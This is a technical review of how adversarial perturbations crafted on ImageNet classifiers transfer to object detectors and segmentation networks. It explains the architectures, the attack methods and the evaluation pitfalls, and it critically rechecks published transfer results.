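# Transfer of adversarial perturbations from image classifiers to object detectors and segmentation networks

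## Classifiers, detectors, segmenters and the perturbations tested on them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a machine-learning model err. Much of the research on these perturbations concerns image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. A perturbation computed on a classifier can also disrupt an object detector, which draws labelled boxes around objects, or a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. This effect on a model that was not used to compute the perturbation is called transfer. Transfer matters in practice because anyone can download classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, whereas the detector in a vehicle or security camera is often proprietary.

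The surrogate is the model on which an attacker or evaluator computes the perturbation, and the victim is the model on which they then test it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has access to the victim's architecture and parameters, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker may still be able to query the victim by submitting an image and observing the output. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge. It classifies transfer between two detectors of the same design with different backbones as gray-box and reserves "black-box" for transfer to a different detection algorithm, so readers need to check which definition a published result uses.

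### What the three kinds of model output

Suppose a street photograph, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, shows a pedestrian and two cars. A classifier shrinks it, commonly to 224 by 224 pixels, and returns a single class, perhaps "minivan". A detector returns a list of objects, which *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) represents as a table with K rows, one for each object found, and six columns for the class, four box coordinates and a confidence score. For this photograph, K should be 3. A segmentation network returns a grid as large as the image, with one class for each of the 600,000 pixels.

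A perturbation can cause only one kind of error in a classifier, a wrong label. It can likewise make a detector give an object the wrong class, but because the number of objects the detector lists, K, varies, it can also make the detector miss an object or report one that is absent.

### Inside a detector

Most detectors consist of a backbone and a head. The backbone is usually a convolutional network, a stack of layers that slide small filters over the image and produce coarser and coarser grids of numbers called feature maps. The head turns the feature maps into boxes and classes.

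Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among its uses. In the original version (Ren, He and colleagues, *Faster R-CNN*, 2015), the backbone reduces the street photograph to a grid of about 60 by 40 cells. A small region proposal network then considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each cell. The anchors come in three sizes and three shapes, and there are roughly 20,000 across the photograph. For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and a correction to the box's position and size.

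Many of the corrected boxes cover the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, discards the others that overlap it beyond a set threshold, and repeats with the next-best remaining box. This leaves about 2,000 proposals, and at test time the best 300 go to the second stage. There the head collects the backbone features inside each proposal, assigns an object class or "background", and adjusts the box again. Another round of NMS, run separately for each class, produces the final list.

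The objectness ranking matters when the list of proposals is short. When Ren and colleagues removed the objectness scores and gave the detector 100 random proposals instead of the 100 best, its mean average precision, a score out of 100 explained below, fell from 55.1 to 44.6. With 1,000 proposals, removing the scores lowered the result by only half a point. A perturbation that only scrambled the ranking could therefore badly hurt a Faster R-CNN detector that uses 100 proposals but barely affect one that uses 1,000.

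One-stage detectors skip the region proposal step. The original YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts one set of class probabilities and two boxes, each with a confidence score, so a single pass yields 98 boxes. YOLO multiplies each box's confidence by the class probabilities and drops boxes with low scores. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) adds only 2 to 3 points of accuracy because the grid already separates most predictions.

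*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, which covers the image far more densely, with about 100,000 anchors. A feature pyramid on its ResNet backbone supplies feature maps at five resolutions, and two small subnetworks process the anchors, one predicting classes and the other box corrections. RetinaNet discards predictions scoring below 0.05, keeps at most 1,000 per pyramid level, merges the levels and runs NMS.

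Nearly all of those anchors contain only background, and their combined loss (the number that training tries to reduce) would far outweigh that of the few that contain objects. Lin and colleagues use a focal loss, which multiplies the usual classification loss by $(1-p_t)^\gamma$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and $\gamma$ is usually 2. An anchor that the model already classifies correctly with probability 0.9 then has its loss divided by 100. As a result, an attacker who computes a perturbation by raising RetinaNet's training loss gets most of the gradient from anchors about which the detector was already unsure.

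DETR, the first of the transformer detectors treated here, has neither anchors nor NMS. As Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) describe in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, a convolutional backbone first shrinks each side of the photograph 32-fold, to about 31 by 19 cells. A transformer encoder then combines information from all the cells through its attention layers. The decoder takes a fixed number of object queries, which are learned vectors unrelated to the queries an attacker sends, and turns each into either one box with a class or "no object". *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) gives the number of queries for COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, as 100. COCO images hold seven objects on average, so most queries should produce "no object".

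During training, an algorithm matches each true object to exactly one of DETR's predictions, choosing the matching with the lowest total cost in class and position. Duplicate boxes are left unmatched and count as errors. According to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020), this trains the decoder's self-attention to remove duplicates, so DETR does not need non-maximum suppression (NMS). Attacks designed to overload or mislead NMS therefore do not apply to DETR.

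### Inside a segmentation network

The fully convolutional network, or FCN, is mostly an image classifier with a new output layer. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) took three ImageNet classifiers, removed the final layer and rewrote the remaining fully connected layers as convolutions, so the network outputs a grid of scores instead of one set. A new layer gives each cell 21 scores, one for each of the 20 object classes in the PASCAL VOC benchmark and one for background. The grid is then upsampled to the size of the image, and each pixel takes the class with the highest score. Outlines are blurred because the grid has only one cell for every 32 pixels, so Long and colleagues added links that bring in finer detail from earlier layers.

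*Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes PSPNet, which keeps a finer grid. Its pretrained ResNet produces a feature map at one eighth of the input size, or 125 by 75 cells for the street photograph. PSPNet averages those features over the whole map and over grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 regions, then attaches the averages to the original features before it labels the pixels. The averages are meant to provide the kind of context FCN missed when it labelled a boat on a river as a car despite the surrounding water. They also let a change in one corner of the image affect labels far away from it.

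DeepLab gathers context with parallel filters that sample the feature map at different spacings, so some cover a narrow area and others a wide one. *Recent progress in semantic image segmentation* (2018) describes this "atrous spatial pyramid pooling" as a way to segment objects robustly at multiple scales. None of the three networks has a proposal stage or NMS.

### Computing a perturbation

Most of the attacks in this field build on projected gradient descent (PGD). Cai and colleagues write its untargeted form, which seeks any error at all, as

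$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{t} + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^{t}),\,y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\delta^t$ the perturbation after $t$ steps, $f$ the surrogate and $y$ its correct output. $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's loss, which grows as the output departs from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction of change in each pixel value that raises the loss fastest. The "sign" function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each gradient entry, and $\lambda$ is the step size. $\Pi_\varepsilon$ limits the change in each pixel value to the budget $\varepsilon$. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with a chosen wrong output $y^*$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that output.

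Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers usually quote the budget on that scale. Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue values are 120, 64 and 250, and the budget is 16/255. Red may end anywhere from 104 to 136, green from 48 to 80, and blue from 234 to 255. With a step of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, red reaches 136 after eight steps. A ninth step would take it to 138, and the projection would return it to 136. The budget is about 6% of the full range, but every pixel may change by that much at once.

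This kind of limit bounds the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Some attacks instead bound the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, or the $L_0$ norm, the number of values changed. Cai and colleagues tested detectors at $L_\infty$ budgets of 10, 20 and 30 and segmentation networks at 8, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A patch confines the change to one region, typically a rectangle, where pixels may take any value. People can see a patch, and an attacker can print it as a sticker, whereas a faint change over the whole image normally requires access to the digital picture.

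A classifier-crafted perturbation uses a classifier as the surrogate, and $\mathcal{L}$ is then usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. A detector-built perturbation uses a detector's outputs or its training loss, which Nguyen and colleagues divide into terms for class, objectness and box position.

PGD tends to exploit peculiarities of its surrogate, and three common additions aim at better transfer:

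- Momentum, in the method known as MI-FGSM, adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one, which steadies the direction of the steps.
- The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image, with some probability, before each gradient computation.
- The translation-invariant method (TI) seeks a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image too, and approximates this cheaply by smoothing the gradient with a small filter.

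Gu and colleagues note that more frequent resizing in DIM improves transfer but somewhat weakens the attack on the surrogate. An evaluator who picks the strongest white-box attack may therefore choose one that transfers poorly.

### Scoring boxes and pixels

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If a true box and a predicted box are both 100 pixels square and the prediction is 20 pixels too far right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5 but as an error at 0.75.

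Average precision (AP) combines such matches with the detector's confidence. Suppose a test set contains two cars and the detector reports three boxes, which are correct, false and correct in falling order of confidence. Precision, the share of reports so far that are correct, is 1 when the detector finds the first car and 2/3 when it finds the second. AP is the average of these two values, 0.83. If a perturbation makes the detector miss the second car, that car contributes 0 and AP drops to 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes, so a car AP of 0.83 and a pedestrian AP of 0.57 give an mAP of 0.70.

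Researchers use the terms AP and mAP differently. Nguyen and colleagues write AP@γ for the average over classes at a single IoU threshold γ and reserve "mAP" for the average over several thresholds, while Carion and colleagues call the multi-threshold average AP. Scores at a single threshold can differ greatly from the multi-threshold average. For example, one RetinaNet model of Lin and colleagues scores 39.1 on COCO averaged over thresholds and 59.1 at a threshold of 0.5 alone. Two studies that report an mAP of 30 under attack may therefore be describing quite different amounts of damage.

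The standard score for segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU), which is computed per class over pixels and then averaged over the classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. If an image has 80 road pixels and 20 pedestrian pixels, and the network labels half of the pedestrian pixels as road, the IoU is 80/90, or 0.89, for road and 10/20, or 0.50, for pedestrian. The mIoU is then 0.69, although 90% of the pixels are labeled correctly. Transfer tests measure how far these scores fall, sometimes using a transfer rate, which is the drop in the victim's score divided by the drop in the surrogate's.

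### Why transfer across tasks is not obvious

PGD crafts a perturbation using the surrogate classifier's loss, which concerns one label and includes no boxes, objectness scores or pixel classes. It therefore doesn't directly target the outputs of a detector or segmentation network, and nothing in its formula ensures that the perturbation will affect them. In the street photograph, the label "minivan" may depend mainly on the nearer car, so a perturbation that changes the label to "trailer truck" could leave the pedestrian's features almost intact.

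Detectors also make redundant predictions: RetinaNet scores many overlapping anchors for each car, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) then discards the duplicates. If a perturbation lowers the score of the best box, a neighbour that NMS would otherwise have removed can take its place. To hide the car, the perturbation must push all of those boxes below the score threshold.

Attacks are difficult to transfer even between models that perform the same task. Cai and colleagues describe it as well known that attacks generated on a single surrogate model do not transfer to arbitrary victim models, and they found that targeted attacks of this kind rarely succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer poorly between detectors because models trained in different ways may rely on different features.

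One reason to expect some transfer is that all four detectors described above, and FCN, start from networks trained on ImageNet classification, and training for the new task may leave part of the original network intact. To save memory, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their VGG-16 backbone only from its third block of layers upward, so the detector's earliest layers are identical to the classifier's. Carion and colleagues trained DETR's backbone at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the transformer. A perturbation that distorts features in such layers alters the input to every later layer, whatever the head computes. But a victim may share only those early features with the surrogate. If its backbone has a different design or different pretraining, it may share no weights, and transfer then depends on how much separately trained networks rely on similar features.

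## Setting up and scoring a transfer test

A transfer test runs the victim model twice on the same images, once with the perturbation and once without, and compares the scores. The difference measures transfer only if nothing else changes. Image size, class lists and attack settings can change by accident, and each can shift a detector's score.

### Choosing the images

A transfer test needs images that neither the surrogate nor the victim was trained on, since models tend to score higher on their training images. Evaluators usually use the validation sets of COCO and PASCAL VOC. KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car, has no public labels for its test images. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) therefore held back a quarter of the training images for testing and retrained their detectors on the rest.

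Errors that a model already makes on clean images can be mistaken for successful attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests transfer between classifiers, avoids this by using only images that every model under comparison labels correctly before the attack. A detector seldom gets a whole street scene right, so a detector test can instead score only the objects that the victim finds in the clean images. This works for attack success rate but not for mAP, which also depends on false boxes and therefore needs all the images. It also leaves out the hardest objects, so the success rate reflects only the objects that the victim detects best.

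The number of images limits how small a difference between attacks the test can detect. If an attack succeeds on half of 100 images, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points; with 500 images, it is about four. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia et al., 2019) used 100 images per task to attack a commercial Google service, because the service charges for each query. If the attacks rank differently on a second random sample of the same size, the set is too small to rank them.

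### Fixing the input size

The simplest procedure is to shrink each photograph to the classifier's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, perturb it and pass the result to the detector. But shrinking alone reduces the detector's accuracy. In the 1000 by 600 street photograph, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 120 high ends up about 9 wide and 45 high. The pedestrian's area falls from 4,800 pixels to about 400, well below the 1,024-pixel threshold Nguyen and colleagues use for small objects. The detector may enlarge the image before processing it, but this doesn't restore the lost detail.

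Shrinking may also make the perturbation look stronger than it is. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN with perturbations computed on two other detectors, its score fell by 27% on small objects and 14% on large ones. A test that shrinks medium-sized pedestrians to small ones therefore puts them in the more vulnerable group.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by running the classifier at the detector's image size, which many convolutional networks allow because their last pooling layer averages over a grid of any size. The evaluator can also compute the perturbation at 224 by 224 and enlarge it to fit the original photograph, but enlarging it blurs the pattern, and some interpolation methods push it over the budget. If the images have to stay small, the victim's clean score must be measured at that size too. The gap between this score and the victim's published one shows how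 much the resizing lowers the score.

Image size can also distort a comparison between surrogates. Lu and colleagues made adversarial images of 224 by 224 pixels with the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and of 299 by 299 with Inception-v3. With PGD at the same settings, the detector YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 33.5 on the COCO images made with VGG-16 and 46.8 on those made with Inception-v3. Part of that difference may come from the larger Inception-v3 images rather than from VGG-16 being a better surrogate. Scores on clean images at both sizes would separate the two effects, but the study's COCO and VOC tables don't include them.

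### Recording the clean baseline

An attack that leaves a detector at 30 mAP has done severe damage if the clean score was 60 but almost none if it was 32. The clean run must use the same weights, software and score thresholds as the attacked run. Nguyen and colleagues point out that software libraries distribute different weights for the same detector and sometimes update them, so a clean score copied from the detector's original paper may be for a different model. They took all their weights from one release of one library and got clean scores of 58.1 for Faster R-CNN and 52.8 for YOLOv3.

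Even with good records, researchers can calculate a fall in score from the wrong baseline. In the same evaluation, one attack lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 58.1 to 45.0, a fall of 22.5%. The reported fall is 14.77%, which results from using YOLOv3's clean score as the baseline. Readers can catch such errors by recomputing a few entries.

Some image sets have no ground truth for the victim's task. Most ImageNet photographs have a class label but no pixel masks, and many have no boxes. Lu and colleagues therefore treated the victim's own predictions on the clean images as the correct answers. The clean score is then perfect by construction, and the attacked score measures how much the output changed, whether or not it got worse. Suppose an image contains two cars, and the detector reports one of them correctly, plus a false car with lower confidence. If a perturbation removes the false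 box, the AP against ground truth stays at 0.5, but the AP against the clean predictions drops from 1.0 to 0.5.

Lu and colleagues scored the Google service in this relative way, but they also printed a row of reference scores that other systems had achieved against ground truth. For object detection, the strongest attack left a score of 32.9, which is a loss of 67.1 points from 100. Subtracting 32.9 from the reference score of 73.2 would wrongly give a loss of 40.3 points.

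### Matching the classes

ImageNet classifiers typically distinguish 1,000 classes, many more than COCO detectors or PASCAL VOC models. This difference hardly matters for an untargeted attack on the classifier, because the evaluator can use the classifier's prediction on the clean image as the label to move away from. The victim's classes, however, must match the test labels. When Lu and colleagues tested a COCO model on VOC images or a VOC model on COCO images, they scored only the 20 classes that the two datasets share.

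Matching classes by name is unreliable. COCO's "couch" and "airplane" are "sofa" and "aeroplane" in VOC, so a script that compares the names would score both classes as total failures. If a class has a clean AP close to zero on a detector that otherwise works well, the cause is usually such a mismatch. In segmentation, the evaluator must also decide how to handle pixels outside the shared classes. A network with VOC labels has no class for a giraffe and will probably label it background. If those pixels are still labeled "giraffe" in the test set, they all count as errors even without an attack.

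Whichever classes are on the final list, the clean and attacked scores must be averages over the same ones. Subtracting an attacked mAP over 20 classes from a clean mAP over 80 doesn't give a meaningful measure of the attack's effect.

### Fixing the budget and the number of steps

A larger perturbation budget makes every attack look better, partly because it distorts the image more. Wang and colleagues found that at a budget of 16/255, the best of seven attacks computed on a ResNet-50 classifier made three other classifiers err on 71.9% of images on average. At 4/255 the figure was 14.3%, although the attack still succeeded on 96.4% of images on ResNet-50 itself. They conclude that success at 16/255 may reflect general distortion and recommend 4/255 for untargeted tests. But a smaller budget also weakens true transfer, so the drop can't show how much of the original success was due to distortion.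 Comparing the attack with a control perturbation at the same budget can show this, and testing at two or more budgets shows how success changes with budget.

Wang and colleagues also ran a targeted version with perturbations of up to 16/255. General distortion is unlikely to produce a chosen label. The best attack's average success rate was 11.7%.

The evaluator should measure the perturbation's size on the image the victim model receives. Saving a perturbed image as a JPEG or resizing it changes the pixel values, so the largest difference from the clean image may then exceed the stated limit.

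The number of steps and the step size determine whether an attack can use its full perturbation budget. PGD with 20 steps of size 1 can move a pixel by 16 only if at least 18 steps go in the same direction (18 forward and 2 back gives 16). With 100 steps of size 4, most pixels can easily reach that limit. Many attack papers use the smaller settings by default, so a new method run with more steps appears much stronger.

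Results from Lu and colleagues on YOLOv3 and COCO show how much step count and step size can affect a comparison of attacks. Their attack, dispersion reduction, used 100 steps of size 4 on VGG-16 and reduced the detector to 19.8 mAP. The older PGD attack reduced it only to 33.5 mAP with 20 steps of size 1, but to 21.6 with the same settings as dispersion reduction. With those settings, MI-FGSM, an older momentum method, reduced it to 19.0 and did slightly better than dispersion reduction.

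Giving every attack the same number of steps is not always fair. Nguyen and colleagues limited every attack to 10 iterations, and a patch attack called DPatch reduced Faster R-CNN's score by only 6.4%. Its designers had used between 1,000 and 20,000 iterations. A better rule is to run each attack until more steps no longer lower the victim's score on a separate set of images, and to report the compute used next to the result.

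### Adding control perturbations

Noise lowers a detector's score even when it isn't adversarial. To estimate how much of the drop comes from this effect, the evaluator adds control perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones to the same images and runs the victim model a third time.

Random noise is the simplest control, and it is best to match the attack's $L_2$ norm as well as its $L_\infty$ budget. If each pixel value changes by a uniformly random amount between −16 and 16, the root-mean-square change is $16/\sqrt{3}$, or about 9. PGD changes many values by the full 16, so its perturbation can be much stronger than noise with the same $L_\infty$ budget. Noise that changes every value by exactly +16 or −16 is too strong if the attack leaves part of its budget unused. In one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran at a budget of 10, the average change started near 10 and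 fell to about 5 after several iterations.

One set of transfer tests on 26 detectors included random noise at a budget of 10 for each detector. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 cut the score of a DETR model by 16.6%, while noise cut it by 5.5%. For the larger of two versions of Grounding DINO, a detector pretrained on images and text, the perturbations cut the score by 4.1% and noise cut it by 2.5%. Noise of the same nominal budget did about a third as much damage as the attack to DETR, and more than half as much to Grounding DINO. Subtracting the noise loss from the attack loss gives a rough estimate of what the computed pattern adds, although the two effects may not be additive.

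Shuffling is a closer control. The evaluator randomly rearranges the rows and columns of the finished perturbation and adds the result to the same image. Shuffling keeps the same values, and therefore the same $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms, but destroys the spatial pattern. If the shuffled perturbation lowers the victim's performance as much as the original does, the drop comes from the perturbation's size rather than its pattern. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) used this control in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* for an attack computed on many pixels or proposals at once.

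Shuffling turns smooth perturbations, such as those from the translation-invariant method, into fine-grained noise. A victim model that shrinks its input averages this noise away, so the control may look harmless only because of the resizing. Adding the perturbation from one image to a different image of the same size keeps both the values and the smoothness, and removes only the match between perturbation and image.

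Controls matter most when an attack deliberately adds noise. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combines patches with natural noise and tests them on detectors the patches were not optimised for. The mAP of a Faster R-CNN fell from 36.9 on clean images to 33.6 with the patch alone and 20.9 with patch and noise. Most of the loss appeared only with noise, so the combined score is weak evidence that the patches themselves transfer. The score with noise alone would show whether the patch adds to the noise's effect.

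### Choosing a success criterion

Researchers usually measure an untargeted attack on a detector by the drop in mAP, either in points or as a percentage of the clean score. Nazeri and colleagues report the fraction that remains, $AP_{adv}/AP_{clean}$, which they call the robustness score. A detector whose mAP drops from 50 to 40 has lost 10 points, or 20%, and has a robustness score of 0.8.

Some studies set a threshold instead. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which tests transfer among detectors and instance segmentation models, marks an attack as successful when the victim's mAP falls below 5. By this criterion, an attack that lowers a detector's mAP from 40 to 6 fails, while one that lowers a weaker detector's mAP from 12 to 4 succeeds. The paper's table also lists clean scores, so readers can calculate how much mAP each attack removed.

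An attack success rate, also called a fooling rate, is the share of images or objects on which an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues left these rates out of their evaluation because definitions of success vary with each study's aims. One attack on their list succeeds only if the detector reports no boxes in an image, so hiding two of the three objects in the street photograph counts as a failure. Under a looser definition, any missed object could count as a success, giving a far higher rate for the same outputs.

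Targeted attacks need a success rule that covers position as well as class. A common rule requires the target label to appear in a box whose IoU with the original object is above 0.3. This threshold is lenient. If one of two identical 100×100-pixel boxes is shifted sideways by half its width, their IoU is 0.33, which is enough to pass here but not at the 0.5 threshold that detection benchmarks often use.

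Success by this rule and loss of mAP can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Suppose a perturbation makes the detector report a low-confidence "truck" over a car while the correct "car" box stays in place. The attack has succeeded because the target label is present, but the car AP is unchanged. Another perturbation might hide every object in the image and reduce mAP to zero without producing any targeted successes. Results on the two measures therefore can't be combined in one ranking, and a test for missed pedestrians should count them directly.

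### Calculating the transfer rate

Nazeri and colleagues write the transfer rate for a perturbation computed on model $n$ and tested on model $m$ as

$$TR_{m,n} = \frac{AP^{m}_{clean} - AP^{m}_{adv(n)}}{AP^{n}_{clean} - AP^{n}_{adv(n)}}$$

Suppose a perturbation lowers the surrogate's AP from 40 to 10 and the victim's from 50 to 35. The victim has lost 15 points and the surrogate 30, so the transfer rate is 50%.

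The ratio becomes unreliable when the perturbation barely lowers the surrogate's score. If the surrogate drops from 40 to 38 and the victim from 50 to 47, the transfer rate is 150%, although neither detector has become much less accurate. The COCO results of Nazeri and colleagues show a milder form of this problem. Perturbations from a DETR model had a transfer rate to Faster R-CNN of 67% with FGSM, a one-step attack, and 55% with PGD, yet PGD did about twice as much damage to Faster R-CNN. FGSM lowered the surrogate's score by only 12.7 points and PGD lowered it by 32.5, so Faster R-CNN lost about 8.5 points to FGSM and 17.8 to PGD. Nazeri and colleagues nonetheless describe FGSM as the attack that transfers best to the other architecture.

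Unequal clean scores cause a different error. If the surrogate loses 30 points of AP, and two victims with clean APs of 60 and 30 each lose half their AP, their transfer rates are 100% and 50%. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a clean AP of 55.3 and the DETR models had between 35 and 38. One FGSM attack halved a DETR model's AP and transferred to Faster R-CNN at a rate of 106%, yet Faster R-CNN lost only about a third of its AP. A rate above 100% doesn't mean that the victim is more fragile than the surrogate.

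When the surrogate is an image classifier, the transfer rate is undefined because a classifier has no AP. Using the classifier's loss of accuracy as the denominator makes the rate computable, but it divides one metric by another. If the attack takes the classifier from 100% accuracy to 0%, as strong white-box attacks nearly do, the denominator is 100 and the rate is just the victim's loss in points divided by 100.

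Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the success rate of the transferred attack by the success rate of the same attack computed on the victim itself. Between two classifiers trained to resist attacks, for example, a transferred attack succeeded on 7.0% of images and the attack on the victim itself on 32.2%, a ratio of 22%. An evaluator can compute the same ratio from losses in AP. If a classifier-crafted perturbation lowers a detector's AP by 10 points and a PGD attack on the detector itself lowers it by 40, the ratio is 25%. The ratio requires white-box access to the victim and becomes unstable when the victim resists the direct attack. Evaluators should always report the plain losses alongside it.

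### Checklist for reading a published transfer table

- **Clean score:** Look for the victim's score on unperturbed images of the same size. Without it, attacked scores can rank attacks on one victim at one image size, but they can't show how much damage any of them did.
- **Reference answers:** Check whether the scores use ground truth or the victim's own clean predictions. A clean score of exactly 100 suggests the second.
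- **Image size:** Compare the size of the perturbed images with the victim's normal input, and check that all surrogates used the same size.
- **Classes and metric:** Find out which classes and IoU thresholds enter the average, and whether they are the same in every column.
- **Attack settings:** Compare budgets, step sizes and step counts between the new method and the older ones. If only default settings appear for the older ones, treat the margin as an upper estimate.
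- **Controls:** Subtract the loss from noise or a shuffled perturbation if the study gives it. If there is no control, be wary of small losses at large budgets.
- **Definition of success:** Read the exact rule behind any success rate before comparing it with another study's.
- **Ratios:** Convert transfer rates and percentages back into points for at least one row, and check that the surrogate's own loss was large.

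## Testing detectors and segmenters with perturbations from ImageNet classifiers

Lu and colleagues (2020) made the fullest direct measurement of this kind of transfer. They computed perturbations on ordinary ImageNet classifiers and tested them on five detectors and two segmentation networks. Even PGD, the simplest of their attacks, left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 4.9. These figures are still the reference point because later studies have tested related questions instead, but Lu and colleagues report no clean baseline and overstate the advantage of their own attack.

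### The 2020 measurement

The three surrogates were VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, all of which anyone can download. Three of the victims were one-stage detectors. YOLOv3 used a DarkNet-53 backbone, RetinaNet used a ResNet-50, and SSD used a small MobileNet. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which adds a pixel mask to each of Faster R-CNN's boxes, used a ResNet-50. The segmentation networks, DeepLabv3 and FCN, used a ResNet-101.

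Lu and colleagues used 1,000 validation images from COCO and 1,000 from PASCAL VOC, and limited the perturbations in every attack to 16/255. Four of the five attacks raise the classifier's loss on the image's label: PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM (which here includes momentum) and TI-DIM, which adds the smoothing of the translation-invariant method to DIM. The fifth, their own dispersion reduction, reduces the spread of the activations in one of the classifier's middle layers and doesn't use the label.

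The table gives the scores on COCO images with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Detector scores are mAP and segmentation scores are mIoU. A lower score means a stronger attack. Every row except the first uses 100 steps of size 4.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DeepLabv3 | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps of size 1 | 33.5 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 37.8 | 26.7 |
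| PGD | 21.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 19.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| DIM | 20.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| TI-DIM | 19.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| Dispersion reduction | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 12.9 |

The FCN score of 22.0 under MI-FGSM is probably a misprint. Lu and colleagues list 15.5 for FCN under DIM with 20 steps, and swapping the two numbers would bring both close to the matching VOC scores, which are 16.5 for MI-FGSM and 22.4 for DIM.

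Dispersion reduction has the lowest score in every column but the first. Over both datasets and all three surrogates, it was the strongest attack in 25 of 30 detector comparisons. The five exceptions were all on YOLOv3, where older attacks did slightly better in five of six comparisons. Lu and colleagues also count 11 wins out of 12 for segmentation, but their printed scores show only 10, because an older attack did slightly more damage to DeepLabv3 on VOC images when the surrogate was VGG-16 and when it was ResNet-152.

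The choice of surrogate mattered more for PGD than for dispersion reduction. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 use the same image size, so their results are comparable. With 100 steps of PGD, Faster R-CNN scored 4.9 on COCO against perturbations from VGG-16 and 8.2 against those from ResNet-152. With dispersion reduction, the scores were 2.5 and 2.3. Perturbations from Inception-v3 lowered the score less with both attacks, but its larger images make that result hard to interpret.

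### How much comes from longer runs

As with YOLOv3, the older attacks lowered Faster R-CNN's score much more when they ran for longer. PGD lowered the score to 9.7 with its default 20 steps of size 1, and to 4.9 with the 100 steps of size 4 used for dispersion reduction. Switching to dispersion reduction lowered it by another 2.4 points.

The other detectors follow the same pattern. Averaged over the five detectors and both datasets, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, the mAP was 23.8 under default PGD, 13.5 under the longer PGD and 9.8 under dispersion reduction. The change in settings therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop from 23.8 to 9.8.

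When the victim is another classifier, extra attack steps can overfit the perturbation to the surrogate and make it transfer less well. Lu and colleagues checked for this in detectors by attacking four of them with 20, 100 and 500 steps, and found no such overfitting with any attack. Their main detection results agree. In 119 of the 120 cases where they ran an older attack with both settings, the stronger settings left the detector with a lower score. In the other case, a Mask R-CNN score rises from 27.7 to 44.6, which looks like another misprint because the same change lowered the scores of all the other detectors.

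Those 120 pairs don't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the step size changed too. The separate test with 20, 100 and 500 steps is better evidence, but it covers only transfer from classifiers to detectors. An attack computed on one segmentation network and tested on another may behave differently.

Dispersion reduction gains much less from a long run because it does most of its damage early. With 20 steps of size 1 on VGG-16, Lu and colleagues reduced Faster R-CNN's score on COCO to 2.9, compared with 9.7 for PGD and 6.5 for TI-DIM after as many steps. They report that 20 steps of dispersion reduction did more damage than 500 steps of any older attack on the four detectors in that test, which didn't include YOLOv3. On YOLOv3, dispersion reduction reached 21.2 after 20 steps, while MI-FGSM reached 19.0 after 100.

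### Checking the claimed advantage

Across Lu and colleagues' 30 detector results, dispersion reduction left an average mAP of 12.8, compared with 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best older attack. The difference is 3.9 points, or 23%. For segmentation, the average mIoUs were 20.0 and 25.9, also a difference of 23%. In their introduction, Lu and colleagues claim "52% lower mAP" and 31% lower mIoU than the best older attack, but these averages don't support either number.

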